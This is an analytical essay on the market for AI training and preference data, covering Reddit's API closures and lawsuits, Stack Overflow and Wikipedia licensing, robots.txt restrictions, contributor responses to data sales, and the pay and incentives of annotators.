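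SerpApi filed antitrust counterclaims against Reddit on 28 August. It argues that Reddit excluded everyone but Google for commercial reasons. It also points out that the exclusion began in July 2024 but Google introduced SearchGuard only in January 2025, so for six months there was no technical barrier of the kind Reddit now relies on. Reddit's lawyer conceded at a hearing that the company is not making DMCA claims about 2024. No court has ruled on the counterclaims. The case was still running in November, when Perplexity stopped trying to hire a law firm that had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

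The Anthropic case probably matters more for alignment data. Search results typically show a title and a few lines of text, and rarely competing comments with their scores, so they can help an answer engine find a recommendation but are a poor source of preference pairs.

### Reddit at the end of 2026

On 30 September 2026, Reddit announced that it would close most of what remained open. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, gives the timetable:

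- Reddit stopped taking new requests for public API access on 31 October.
- On 13 November it was to end its RSS feeds, which let software check a subreddit for new posts without logging in.
- From 12 January 2027 it will start to remove unregistered programs from the API.
- In March 2027 it will end public access for everyone else.

Developers of moderation tools can move to Reddit's own app platform. Academic researchers and others will need an agreement with the company unless their work fits on that platform. Existing agreements will continue, according to the title of MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026).

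A month later Reddit said that it would become a site mainly for people who log in. It planned to start testing this outside the United States before the end of the year. Visitors who follow a search result or a shared link will still see the linked content. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, told Fischer that he had resisted the change because he believed in the open internet. He cited better ad targeting and protection against scraping as reasons for it. The company says most unauthorised scraping takes place on pages that visitors can see without an account.

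Google's licence is close to expiring. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Reddit had discussed ending Google's access for AI training. When asked about this on Reddit's second-quarter earnings call, Huffman said "the range of outcomes is wide", according to The Next Web's *Reddit just beat its numbers*. He complains that Google's AI summaries answer questions on the search page, so fewer people click through to Reddit. Google disputes that websites in general are losing traffic this way and says total clicks to them have stayed relatively stable. Reddit has warned that its daily users could fall by a low double-digit percentage in the last quarter of 2026 if the decline in search traffic persists.

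In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms hold back data when they fear the buyer, and Reddit now has reason to fear Google. Even a generous renewal would be a poor bargain if it cost Reddit a noticeable share of its advertising business, which earns almost 18 times as much as everything else it does. Refusing would also be hard because, according to The Next Web, a site outside Britain cannot leave Google's AI summaries without also giving up its ordinary search links.

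Reddit's shares fell 21% after it announced results without any new data deal. *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the fall to investors' disappointment over the lack of new licences, while The Next Web attributes it to search traffic. Either way, Reddit has not yet found the large number of buyers that a nonrival good could in principle have.

### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

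Stack Overflow contributors publish under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt their answers, even commercially, if they credit the writer and share adaptations under the same terms. For years the company also released a free download of the whole Stack Exchange network every few months. It included questions, answers, votes and acceptances, which are all that is needed to build the pairs that Askell and colleagues used.

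The company interrupted these downloads in 2023 and resumed them after users objected. In July 2024 it moved them from the Internet Archive to its own site. People now have to log in and confirm that they won't use the file to train a large language model. Users protested that this condition conflicts with the open licence. It is also easy to get around, since someone who gets a copy from a third party never has to agree to it.

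In the same year, Stack Overflow sold access to its posts through a paid interface called OverflowAPI, to Google in February and to OpenAI in May. The companies didn't publish a price. Since the licence on those posts already permits copying, the buyers were paying mainly for prompt, convenient delivery and a lower risk of a dispute.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, also sells convenient access to its text. Its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, has operated since 2021 and offers fast updates, a consistent format and guaranteed reliability. Google was an early customer, and in January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity as others. But anyone can still download the complete text and edit history without paying or logging in, so a small laboratory can assemble comparisons from edits that reverted vandalism, as Anthropic did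 in 2021.

| | Reddit | Stack Overflow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may reuse the text | Reddit's licensees, or anyone with the writer's permission | Anyone, under an open licence | Anyone, under an open licence |
| Free bulk access | Ends in March 2027 | After login and a promise not to train a language model | Open to all |
| What AI developers pay for | Permission and delivery | Delivery and legal comfort | Speed, format and reliability |

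Not every platform can take Wikimedia's approach, because Wikimedia gets most of its funding from donations and has no advertising to protect. Even so, AI crawlers are a burden on it. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that bots caused 65% of its most expensive traffic.

### How much of the web has closed

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how far such restrictions had spread. The study examined about 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three public training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Roughly 4,000 were the largest sources, and 10,000 were a random sample. For each domain, the team recovered monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a domain as restricted by robots.txt if the file completely barred at least one crawler on a list that covered five AI developers and archives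 such as Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web.

In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three datasets came from domains with such a bar. By April 2024 the share was 5–7%. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Terms of service restricted much more of the text. About 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use, although many of those terms were older than the AI boom.

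News sites, forums and social media accounted for most of the new restrictions. Forums also supply the user votes that alignment datasets use, so the overall figure of 5% probably understates the effect on alignment data.

These percentages describe permission to collect the text again. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, so a developer who already had a copy lost nothing when a website changed its file in 2023, but may lose access to newer text. A site counts as restricted for everyone even if it bars only OpenAI's crawler, but it doesn't count if it closes most of its pages and leaves some open.

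The trend seems to have continued among news publishers. *Is Misinformation More Open?*, a 2025 study, found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to almost 60% in May 2025, compared with 9% of sites known for misinformation. A crawler that obeys every robots.txt file would therefore collect less news, and a larger share of it would come from misinformation sites. It is uncertain whether forums follow the same pattern, because careful and careless forums may have equally strong commercial reasons to block crawlers.

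### Charging by the page

A website can use its robots.txt file to refuse crawlers, but not to set a price for access. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began testing a system called pay per crawl that lets sites charge AI crawlers. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare responds with a "payment required" code and a price. If the crawler's operator accepts, the crawler repeats the request and receives the page, and Cloudflare passes the payment to the site.

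A machine-readable licence states a site's conditions in a form that software can act on. Reddit, Yahoo and other companies backed one such standard, Really Simple Licensing, in September 2025. A site can use it to ask for attribution, a subscription, a fee per crawl, or a fee each time a model uses the page to answer someone.

Charging by the page would suit small buyers better than a flat licence. If a forum charges one cent a page and one page in five contains a usable preference pair, each pair costs five cents. A collection the size of SHP (385,563 pairs) would then cost about $19,000. A university group might be able to pay that, but not $60 million a year for a flat licence. But charging by the page works only if operators identify their crawlers honestly, and a fee for fetching a page doesn't necessarily include the right to train on it. ykevinzhang (2026), in *Reddit, AI, and the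 Era of Data Silos*, considers both charging by use and flat licences as replacements for the old exchange of free text for visitors, and finds it unclear what will replace that exchange.

### Who loses what

Restrictions could reduce the total amount of text that reaches AI developers. The most direct test comes from Fan and colleagues, who in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without the sites that had opted out of crawling. Obeying the opt-outs made almost no difference to general knowledge but harmed performance in specialised areas such as biomedicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the material. That experiment concerns pretraining. Forum votes may be more like biomedicine, because few sites have them in quantity and general web pages can't replace them. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on a reward model.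 (A separate possibility, that people write less once a platform sells their posts, would reduce the text itself and not only access to it.)

Another problem is that only some developers can afford certain text, and the licensing deals are the main evidence for this. Google and OpenAI have licences from both Reddit and Stack Overflow, while Reddit is suing Anthropic and Perplexity. But robots.txt restrictions partly favour less conspicuous developers, who could still collect text that OpenAI had to buy. Longpre and colleagues found that, among the largest sources of C4, sites that supplied 25.9% of the tokens barred OpenAI's crawler, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic's and 4.1% for Meta's. This advantage shrinks as sites replace these voluntary restrictions with logins and general bans, which apply to everyone without a contract.

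Nobody knows how much a licence improves a chatbot's behaviour. Askell and colleagues found that forum pairs helped most where other comparisons were scarce. If that still holds, a small company that can't afford many annotators would gain the most from a licence but be the least able to buy one. A large developer can commission comparisons, so losing the forum may make little difference to it.

The clearest losses are in academic and open research. Researchers lost Pushshift in 2023 and will lose Reddit's public API in 2027, and they must now promise not to train a language model on the official Stack Exchange download. Many also rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, instead of running their own crawlers, so they lose access to sites that bar it. Those sites supplied 13.3% of the tokens in Longpre and colleagues' sample, compared with 9.8% for sites that barred Google's AI crawler.

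Old copies partly make up for the loss of access. The Stanford pairs remain available, but they contain judgements from early 2023 or before, about comments written by people who mostly had never used a chatbot. Open researchers can use these pairs to refine their methods, but not to check whether today's Reddit users prefer the same things, which a company with a licence can do.

### Does a developer need a licence?

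In the United States, who can still get the text depends first on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, how far the new use transforms the work and whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but that its storage of pirated copies was not. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but warned that such training will often be illegal because models can be used to flood the market with competing works.

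Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement shows that a developer can face large costs over how it acquired text, but it sets no precedent on whether training on lawfully acquired text needs a licence.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that ROSS Intelligence's use of summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool was not fair use. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in pending AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately. That reasoning could be a problem for AI developers that train on forum posts, because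 chatbots compete with forums for the questions people once brought to Stack Overflow. The comparison is weaker for a reward model, which learns which of two answers voters preferred and doesn't reproduce either one.

Copyright is a weak tool for controlling preference data. American copyright law doesn't protect facts, and the number of votes an answer received is probably a fact. The answers are protected, but the rights belong to thousands of contributors, few of whom have enough at stake to sue.

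Contracts and technical barriers therefore matter more, and courts don't treat all barriers alike. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein ruled in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* that crawling a site in defiance of robots.txt doesn't violate the DMCA's ban on circumvention, according to the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025). A login page is a real obstacle by comparison. It also strengthens the platform's contract argument, since users must accept the terms to open an account. Reddit's plan to put more of its site behind a login could improve its legal position as well as its defences against bots.

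European law gives more weight to signals like robots.txt. Commercial developers may copy text they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out, and for online text the opt-out must be machine-readable. Research organisations have a separate exception, which rights holders can't block this way. But it covers only text the researchers can already lawfully access, so it doesn't give them access to a closed API.

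### The argument over toll booths

Platforms have a reasonable case for charging, since they pay for servers and software and lose advertising income when a chatbot answers a question with material from their pages. A contract also lets them set conditions. Reddit's suit accuses Anthropic of ignoring the privacy choices Reddit promised its users. Someone who deletes a post is unlikely to get it removed from a copy that a scraper made without permission.

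The journalist Mike Masnick has repeatedly criticized Reddit's lawsuits, in Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) and again, after Google's first defeat, in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* (Masnick, 2026). He argues that when companies charge AI developers for access, they lock out everyone else too. He adds that Reddit's users hold the copyright in the posts it is suing over, and that SerpApi took those posts from Google's pages, not Reddit's. SerpApi's founder, Julien Khaleghy, says in a statement (SerpApi, 2026) that people posted on Reddit publicly and freely, and that Reddit now wants to make money from what they wrote. SerpApi also makes money from these posts and, like Reddit, doesn't pay the people who wrote them.

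Masnick's point about bystanders is better supported. Small search engines and academics lost access even though they had no part in the dispute over chatbots. A platform could charge AI developers and still exempt researchers and archives, as Reddit once promised to do for the Internet Archive. The drawback for the platform is that AI developers can download any dataset that a university is allowed to publish.

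## How contributors respond when their writing is sold

Buyers who license text pay for new posts as well as existing ones, but people who learn that their work trains AI may post less, post different things or leave. The supply response is the difference between what people contribute once they know about this use and what they would have contributed otherwise.

The effect of a data deal on how much contributors write is hard to observe. Suppose the members of a gardening forum post 1,000 answers in the month before a deal and 800 in the same month a year later. If the forum was already shrinking and would have fallen to 950 anyway, and another 100 answers were never written because people took their questions to a chatbot, the deal accounts for only 50 of the 200 lost answers.

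Three causes are easy to confuse:

- Objection: contributors dislike the platform handing their work to AI developers.
- Replacement: people ask a chatbot instead of the forum, so there are fewer questions to answer.
- Lost recognition or traffic: people still use what contributors wrote, but they read it through a chatbot or a search summary, so the writers get fewer votes, thanks and visitors.

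A platform that turns down every deal avoids objections to the sale of contributors' writing, but not replacement. The cause also affects how many preference pairs a forum loses, because replacement mainly removes questions, while objection could remove the people who answer them. If a quarter of the questions disappear along with their answers, the forum loses a quarter of its pairs. If the questions remain but each answer has a 25% chance of never appearing, both answers in a pair appear only 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of the time, and the forum loses about 44% of its pairs.

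### Photographers on Unsplash

The best evidence on contributors' objections concerns photographs. Unsplash is a stock image site with about 6 million photos and illustrations, whose contributors let anyone use their pictures for free, even commercially. In the summer of 2020, the company launched an AI research programme by releasing a dataset of 25,000 images. In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, Peukert and colleagues (2024) treated the release as a natural experiment, in which an outside event sorts people into groups that researchers can compare. One group was 8,298 contributors with work in the dataset, and the other was 3,754 who were eligible but had none in it.

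Contributors whose photos were included in the release left Unsplash at a higher rate than usual and substantially slowed their uploads. Professional and more successful photographers reacted more strongly than amateurs. The variety and novelty of uploads also changed, so the release affected both the kind and the number of pictures future models could learn from. Peukert and colleagues calculated that supply would drop by 39% if Unsplash released everyone's work, although they put the drop at half in their introduction.

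That extrapolation is shaky, because people may react differently when a platform includes everybody than when it picks them out. The comparison itself is more convincing. The pandemic disrupted photography in 2020, but for both groups. Replacement by AI images can't explain the difference, since the public had no capable image generators yet. Lost traffic is also unlikely, because the dataset held only about three images per included contributor. That leaves objection to AI training, which may include fear of future competition. AI training put off some of these photographers even though they had already agreed to let companies use their pictures for free.

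Unsplash gave the dataset away, so nobody was objecting to a sale. Contributors might have reacted more strongly to a deal that earned the platform money.

### From photographs to forum answers

Like Unsplash's photographers, most forum contributors work unpaid, under terms that let others reuse their work. If the most skilled people also react most strongly on forums, the best answers would disappear first, and more of the comparisons used to train a reward model would be between mediocre answers.

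But forum contributors may be slower to leave than Unsplash photographers. A photograph on Unsplash also advertises the photographer, who can show the same picture elsewhere. An answer on Stack Overflow responds to a particular person's question, and someone who leaves loses the audience that made answering worthwhile. Alignment data also depends on votes, which the Unsplash study didn't cover. Voting on Stack Overflow is anonymous and takes one click, so a person who stops writing in protest may well keep voting.

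People can change their judgements when they believe an AI will learn from them, even if they provide just as many. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. People who believed that their decisions would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even though this cost them money. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants each, who played for $1 to $6. However, nobody in these experiments sold anything, and the participants had no community to feel loyal to or betrayed by.

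### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow's decline is the best known in forum writing. The number of weekly posts on the site had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016. In the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it fell from about 60,000 to 40,000.

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four other sites to separate ChatGPT's effect from other changes in the use of technical forums. Two were mathematics forums, chosen because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. The other two were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese programming forum, chosen because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China. Using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack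 Overflow, they estimated that ChatGPT reduced posting on Stack Overflow by 15% on average over the six months after its release, and by about 25% by the end of that period. They consider 25% a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably drew some posts away from the comparison sites too.

The votes on posts hardly changed, and beginners and experts cut back on posting about equally. A developer building preference pairs would therefore have found fewer new posts of about the same quality. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) reports that the questions also changed after ChatGPT, so newer pairs cover a different mix of problems.

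The study identifies replacement rather than objection, partly because its data end in May 2023, nine months before Stack Overflow's deal with Google and a year before the one with OpenAI. Its comparison sites also help separate the two explanations. Three of the four belong to the same Stack Exchange network, so resentment of the company should have reduced posting there too. They differed from Stack Overflow mainly in how useful or available ChatGPT was to their members. Posting also generally fell most in the most widely used programming languages, where ChatGPT had the most text to learn from, which is consistent with replacement. Some programmers may have stopped posting because they were annoyed that ChatGPT had learned from their answers, but that would be an objection to training, not to a licensing deal.

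The size of the effect is less certain. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, point out that if we measure the effect by comparing Stack Overflow with other websites, we also credit ChatGPT with the effects of anything else that happened only on Stack Overflow. They also note that Xue and colleagues estimated the average decline at 2.6% in a 2023 conference paper and at 14% in the 2026 version of the same study.

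### Reddit communities that kept posting

In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a decline on Stack Overflow, but none in Reddit's communities for software developers. They attribute the difference to people visiting Reddit partly for recognition and shared experience, which a chatbot can't provide as easily as it provides code. They found that newer users were the most likely to leave Stack Overflow, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines at every level of experience.

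In another study of Reddit, Gao and Hahn (2025) reached a different result, estimating that posting in 17 advice communities fell by about 8%. They compared each community with itself a year earlier, so they couldn't separate ChatGPT's effect from a decline already under way.

Ibrahim and Zaki tried to fix this problem by comparing 26 communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law, money and computer trouble, with 90 communities for hobbies such as knitting, where members mostly post projects and photographs. Between December 2022 and May 2023, posting in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, compared with the same months a year earlier. The margin of error includes a decline of up to 3.4%.

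They then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when its true effect had to be zero. This check showed that communities for casual curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, had been shrinking by about 18% a year since long before the launch. That decline explains their most alarming result, an 18% fall in posts to those communities after the launch, which would easily pass the usual test of statistical significance.

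The number of posts could hold steady even as people wrote fewer of them, if chatbots wrote more. Ibrahim and Zaki ran a detector on 274,411 posts and estimated that the share of machine-written text had grown by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones. Comments are the part of Reddit that preference datasets use. Two detectors detected no extra growth in machine-written comments in advice communities, but neither could reliably recognise comments from all four language models in the test.

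Even this careful design can't show whether contributors objected to Reddit's licences. Reddit sells the posts of both knitters and legal advisers, so if both groups wrote 10% less in protest, the difference between them would stay the same. A longer comparison, between 2021–22 and 2024–25, shows a 24% relative rise in advice posts, but it can't isolate the effect of the licences either, because the later period includes both the licensing deal with Google and the launch of Google's AI summaries.

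### Fewer readers, fewer thanks

Recognition affects how much people contribute. In an experiment on Stack Overflow between June and October 2022, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (*Good Question!*, 2026) gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions and followed 22,856 users. Within four weeks, 18.4% of those given an upvote had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3% of the others. They were also slightly more likely to ask another question (28.8% against 27.1%), but only the effect on answering was still detectable after twelve weeks. Part of the reason is that an upvote makes a question more visible, which helps it get an answer, and people who get help seem more willing to give it.

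A second upvote had no further effect. If the same holds in reverse, a drop in readership would mainly discourage people who go from one vote to none, and would hardly affect contributors whose answers still attract dozens of votes. The experiment only added votes, though, so it didn't test this.

Lost traffic can also remove the income that pays for writing. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) describes Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for designing web pages. Weekly downloads have risen steadily, but its creator reports that visits to the documentation have fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. Programmers who get their instructions from an AI assistant don't see the products the company sells. The fall in revenue may have other causes, and evidence from a company's documentation may not apply to forums.

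On Reddit, AI summaries seem to have had the opposite effect. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compared ordinary communities, which Google's summaries draw on, with adult ones. The summaries raised daily comments by 12% and the number of commenters by about as much, so the increase came from more people commenting, not from regulars writing more. More comments per question would mean more possible preference pairs. The result is for comments, not visits, so it doesn't contradict Reddit's complaint that it loses clicks to Google.

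### The Stack Overflow protest of 2024

Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI produced the most visible objection so far. After the company announced it in May 2024, some contributors replaced their answers with gibberish or protest messages, and others changed their usernames to say they no longer fed AI. Users could edit their posts but not delete them, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*. One user who had replaced their highest-rated answers with protest messages reported being suspended.

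In *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*, Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026) found that rollbacks, where moderators restore an earlier version of a post, spiked around the time of the announcement. They call the vandalism data poisoning, though the protesters were not trying to teach a model any particular behaviour. It could still have damaged preference data, because an edited answer keeps its votes. Until a moderator restored the original, a program that builds preference pairs from votes could have recorded a row of h's as the better answer.

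On the site's discussion board, the announcement of the OpenAI deal received 1,065 more downvotes than upvotes, and the announcement of the Google deal received 459 more. Scholtz and colleagues analysed 81 influential posts written in response to these and related announcements. Opinions were 98% negative on how the company credits contributors and 99% negative on compensation. "We are literally curating Google's data set for free", one contributor wrote. People who join such discussions are probably angrier than those who don't, so these percentages probably overstate discontent among the membership as a whole.

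A protest is also weak evidence of how much people will go on to write. Scholtz and colleagues explicitly draw no causal conclusion from the loss of contributors in the same period, and no published study appears to isolate the effect of a licensing deal on contributions. A deal usually covers every contributor at once, so there is no comparison group, and Stack Overflow signed its deals when ChatGPT was already drawing questions away. A platform could measure the effect by licensing some communities' writing a few months before others'.

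### Who gets the licensing money

Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, 7 compensate the people who created the material. In the other 17, the company keeps all the money, and contributors such as Reddit's users, News Corp's journalists and researchers who publish with Wiley get none. By contrast, *Le Monde*'s journalists receive 25% of the revenue, a share they obtained through their union, and HarperCollins splits the $5,000 for each book equally with the author.

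Revenue from forum posts is harder to divide among contributors than revenue from books, which each have a known author and a price. If Reddit had passed on 25% of its "other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026, the same share that *Le Monde* passes on from its AI income, and split it evenly across all posts and comments, someone who had written 1,000 of them would have received about 44 cents. Reddit could pay more for the few posts that developers value most, but it would first have to identify them.

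People may contribute less for a small payment than for none. In a 2000 study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, students went door to door collecting for charity. Those who got no commission collected the most, those on a 10% commission somewhat less, and those on 1% the least. Economists call this effect crowding out, because a payment can make people see a favour as a badly paid job. Wachs and colleagues cite this line of research for the view that money tends to weaken people's own reasons for contributing, while symbolic recognition can strengthen them.

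The argument is weaker once a platform has started selling its contributors' writing. The students were helping a charity, whereas Stack Overflow's contributors know that a company earns money from their answers. Some have already stopped seeing their work as a favour to other programmers, and a share of the revenue might restore some of their willingness to contribute. But payment could also attract people who have no interest in the forum. A fixed fee per answer would reward anyone who pastes in text from a chatbot, and the platform would have to spend part of the revenue on catching them.

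Crediting contributors is cheaper than paying them, and the protesters also asked for credit. Stack Overflow says its licensees must commit to giving it, which is feasible when a chatbot quotes an answer. It isn't feasible for a reward model, which combines millions of votes into a single score that can't be traced to the person whose answer made the difference.

### Wages, strikes and unions

Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues argued in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018) that companies wrongly regard data as a free by-product of their services, and should pay the people who generate it as they would pay workers. Payment would give contributors a reason to supply what models need, rather than whatever they happen to post. The main objection is that competition between similar people keeps the price of their information low, as it did for Ana and Ben, and a forum contributor would have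 no hourly wage to rely on instead.

Data leverage relies on pressure instead of wages. Vincent and colleagues argued in 2021 that technology companies depend on the public's data, so people can put pressure on them by withholding their data, damaging it or taking it to a competitor. The weakness is that developers keep the copies they already have, so a strike by forum writers affects only future text. Each writer also has an incentive to let others strike. Wachs and colleagues conclude that in practice developers have had leverage over contributors, who lost readers and activity to ChatGPT.

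Strikes may work better for daily tasks that a platform needs, such as moderation, because an archive of old answers can't replace that work. In June 2023, Stack Overflow's moderators stopped work after the company overturned a ban on AI-generated answers. The strike letter had 125 moderators' signatures. Over the next two months, the site closed noticeably fewer questions as unsuitable, and reports piled up. But the dispute was about AI-generated answers, not licensing, so it doesn't show that moderators could win a share of licensing revenue.

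Collective bargaining addresses the low individual price most directly. A buyer who approaches Ana and Ben separately can buy both sets of data for $12, but if they agree to sell only together, they can hold out for the $20 they stand to lose. *Le Monde*'s journalists had the advantage of a single employer and an existing union, whereas forum contributors often use pseudonyms, live in many countries and have no employer. In the United States, independent sellers who fix a price together may also break antitrust law, which exempts employees' unions. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that data unions, which try to bargain for people in this position, are still at an early stage.

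A data union would also need its members' permission, and asking for it could change the data. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) point out that people who agree to AI training may differ systematically from those who refuse. If the members most worried about AI refuse, a union could get a better price for judgements that represent the forum less well.

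## Paid annotators: prices, effort and honest work

Unlike most forum contributors, annotators are paid for their judgements, but paying them by the hour or by the comparison doesn't guarantee attention. An annotator who reads two long medical answers closely and one who picks at random both record only a choice between A and B.

### The industry at the end of 2026

Scale AI, one of the best-known data vendors, recruits gig workers through its platforms Outlier and Remotasks. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the company. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, reports that Google, until then a major customer, cut ties with Scale after the deal. Google had an obvious reason to worry, because a vendor sees a developer's prompts and often the responses of unreleased models, and a competitor now owned nearly half of Scale.

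Other vendors specialise in professionals. Mercor, based in San Francisco, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The daily total is the company's own figure. It averages about $133 per person, or 20 minutes' work at $400 an hour, the highest rate that recruiters now advertise. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Handshake AI recruits students and graduates as well as professionals. On Prolific, a British platform for data work, experts now make up 30% of participants.

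Rubrics help explain how a developer can afford to pay an attorney $400 an hour. If she compares ten pairs of answers in an hour, each preference pair costs $40. If she spends the hour writing a rubric instead, and a model uses it to grade 1,000 answers, the human part of each grade costs 40 cents. Non-specialists are cheaper, but they may not notice which of two well-written legal answers cites the wrong deadline. It is hard to tell how far spending has moved from cheap comparisons to rubrics, because the phrase used in the adverts, "help train next-generation AI systems", could mean either.

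An advertised rate also doesn't show how many people earn it, or for how many hours. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, gives a very different picture, based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Median pay was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% got paid for that time. At the median rate, someone with 29 paid hours and 8 unpaid ones averages $11.76 an hour.

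The union has an interest in showing poor conditions, and dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to answer. Some respondents rate search results, so not all of them produce alignment data. Still, the survey and the adverts can both be accurate, because the survey describes general annotators with few alternatives, while the adverts are aimed at professionals whom a vendor has to attract away from well-paid work.

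Jobs can also disappear when one customer leaves. In April 2026, the annotation company Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). By November, Sama was winding down. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the company gave lawsuits as a reason in a letter to its creditors.

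Mercor, by contrast, plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to sell to Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, which cites two people with knowledge of the plan. A vendor that works for competing developers in several countries can keep its specialists busier than one that depends on a single contract. It also has to convince each customer that it won't pass on what it learns from the others, which Scale found harder to do once Meta owned 49% of it.

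### Moral hazard

Moral hazard arises when one party chooses how much effort to make, the other can't observe that choice, and the first doesn't bear all the consequences of making too little. Annotation fits this description. An annotator comparing two chatbot answers knows whether she read both, but the vendor doesn't, and if the chatbot later gives worse advice, nobody will trace it back to her.

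Suppose that judging a pair carefully costs an annotator $1 more, in time and concentration, than picking at random. The vendor checks some of the pairs and pays a bonus for each one that passes. Careful judgements pass 80% of the time and random ones 50%. If the vendor checks 10% of pairs, care raises the chance of a bonus by 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percentage points. The bonus must therefore be at least $1/0.03, or about $33, to make care worthwhile. If the vendor checks half the pairs, a bonus of about $6.70 is enough. In general:

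minimum bonus = extra cost of care / (share of pairs checked × difference in pass rates)

Both schemes cost the vendor an average of $2.67 in bonuses per carefully judged pair (0.1 × 0.8 × $33.33 in one and 0.5 × 0.8 × $6.67 in the other). Checking rarely and paying large bonuses saves the vendor money on inspections but exposes the annotator to more risk. Over 100 carefully judged pairs she can expect $267 either way, but her bonus income will typically vary by about $90 when the vendor checks a tenth of the pairs and by about $33 when it checks half. Someone with rent to pay may refuse the riskier terms unless the base wage is higher.

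Vendors have the same incentive. If they charge per finished comparison, they earn as much for a careless one as for a careful one, unless the customer finds out.

### Why preferences are hard to check

Since preference pairs usually have no true label, an inspector who disagrees with an annotator may simply have different taste.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Two careful people drawn from this population both pick A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 and both pick B with probability 0.4 × 0.4, so they agree 52% of the time. An annotator who flips a coin agrees with the inspector 50% of the time. The bonus formula then gives absurd amounts, if care still costs $1 a pair:

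| How people's preferences split | Careful annotator agrees with inspector | Minimum bonus, 10% checked | Minimum bonus, 50% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 82% | $31 | $6.25 |
| 75–25 | 62.5% | $80 | $16 |
| 60–40 | 52% | $500 | $100 |

Liu and colleagues examined how many preference pairs an inspector would have to check to tell careful annotators from partly careless ones. For each pair in four real datasets, they estimated what share of people would prefer one response over the other, then calculated the smallest error that any test could achieve. In three of the datasets, reasonably reliable results required checking between 100 and 500 pairs per annotator. In the fourth, most pairs had a clear winner and far fewer checks were enough. These figures are optimistic because they assume the inspector knows exactly how the population's preferences split on every pair.

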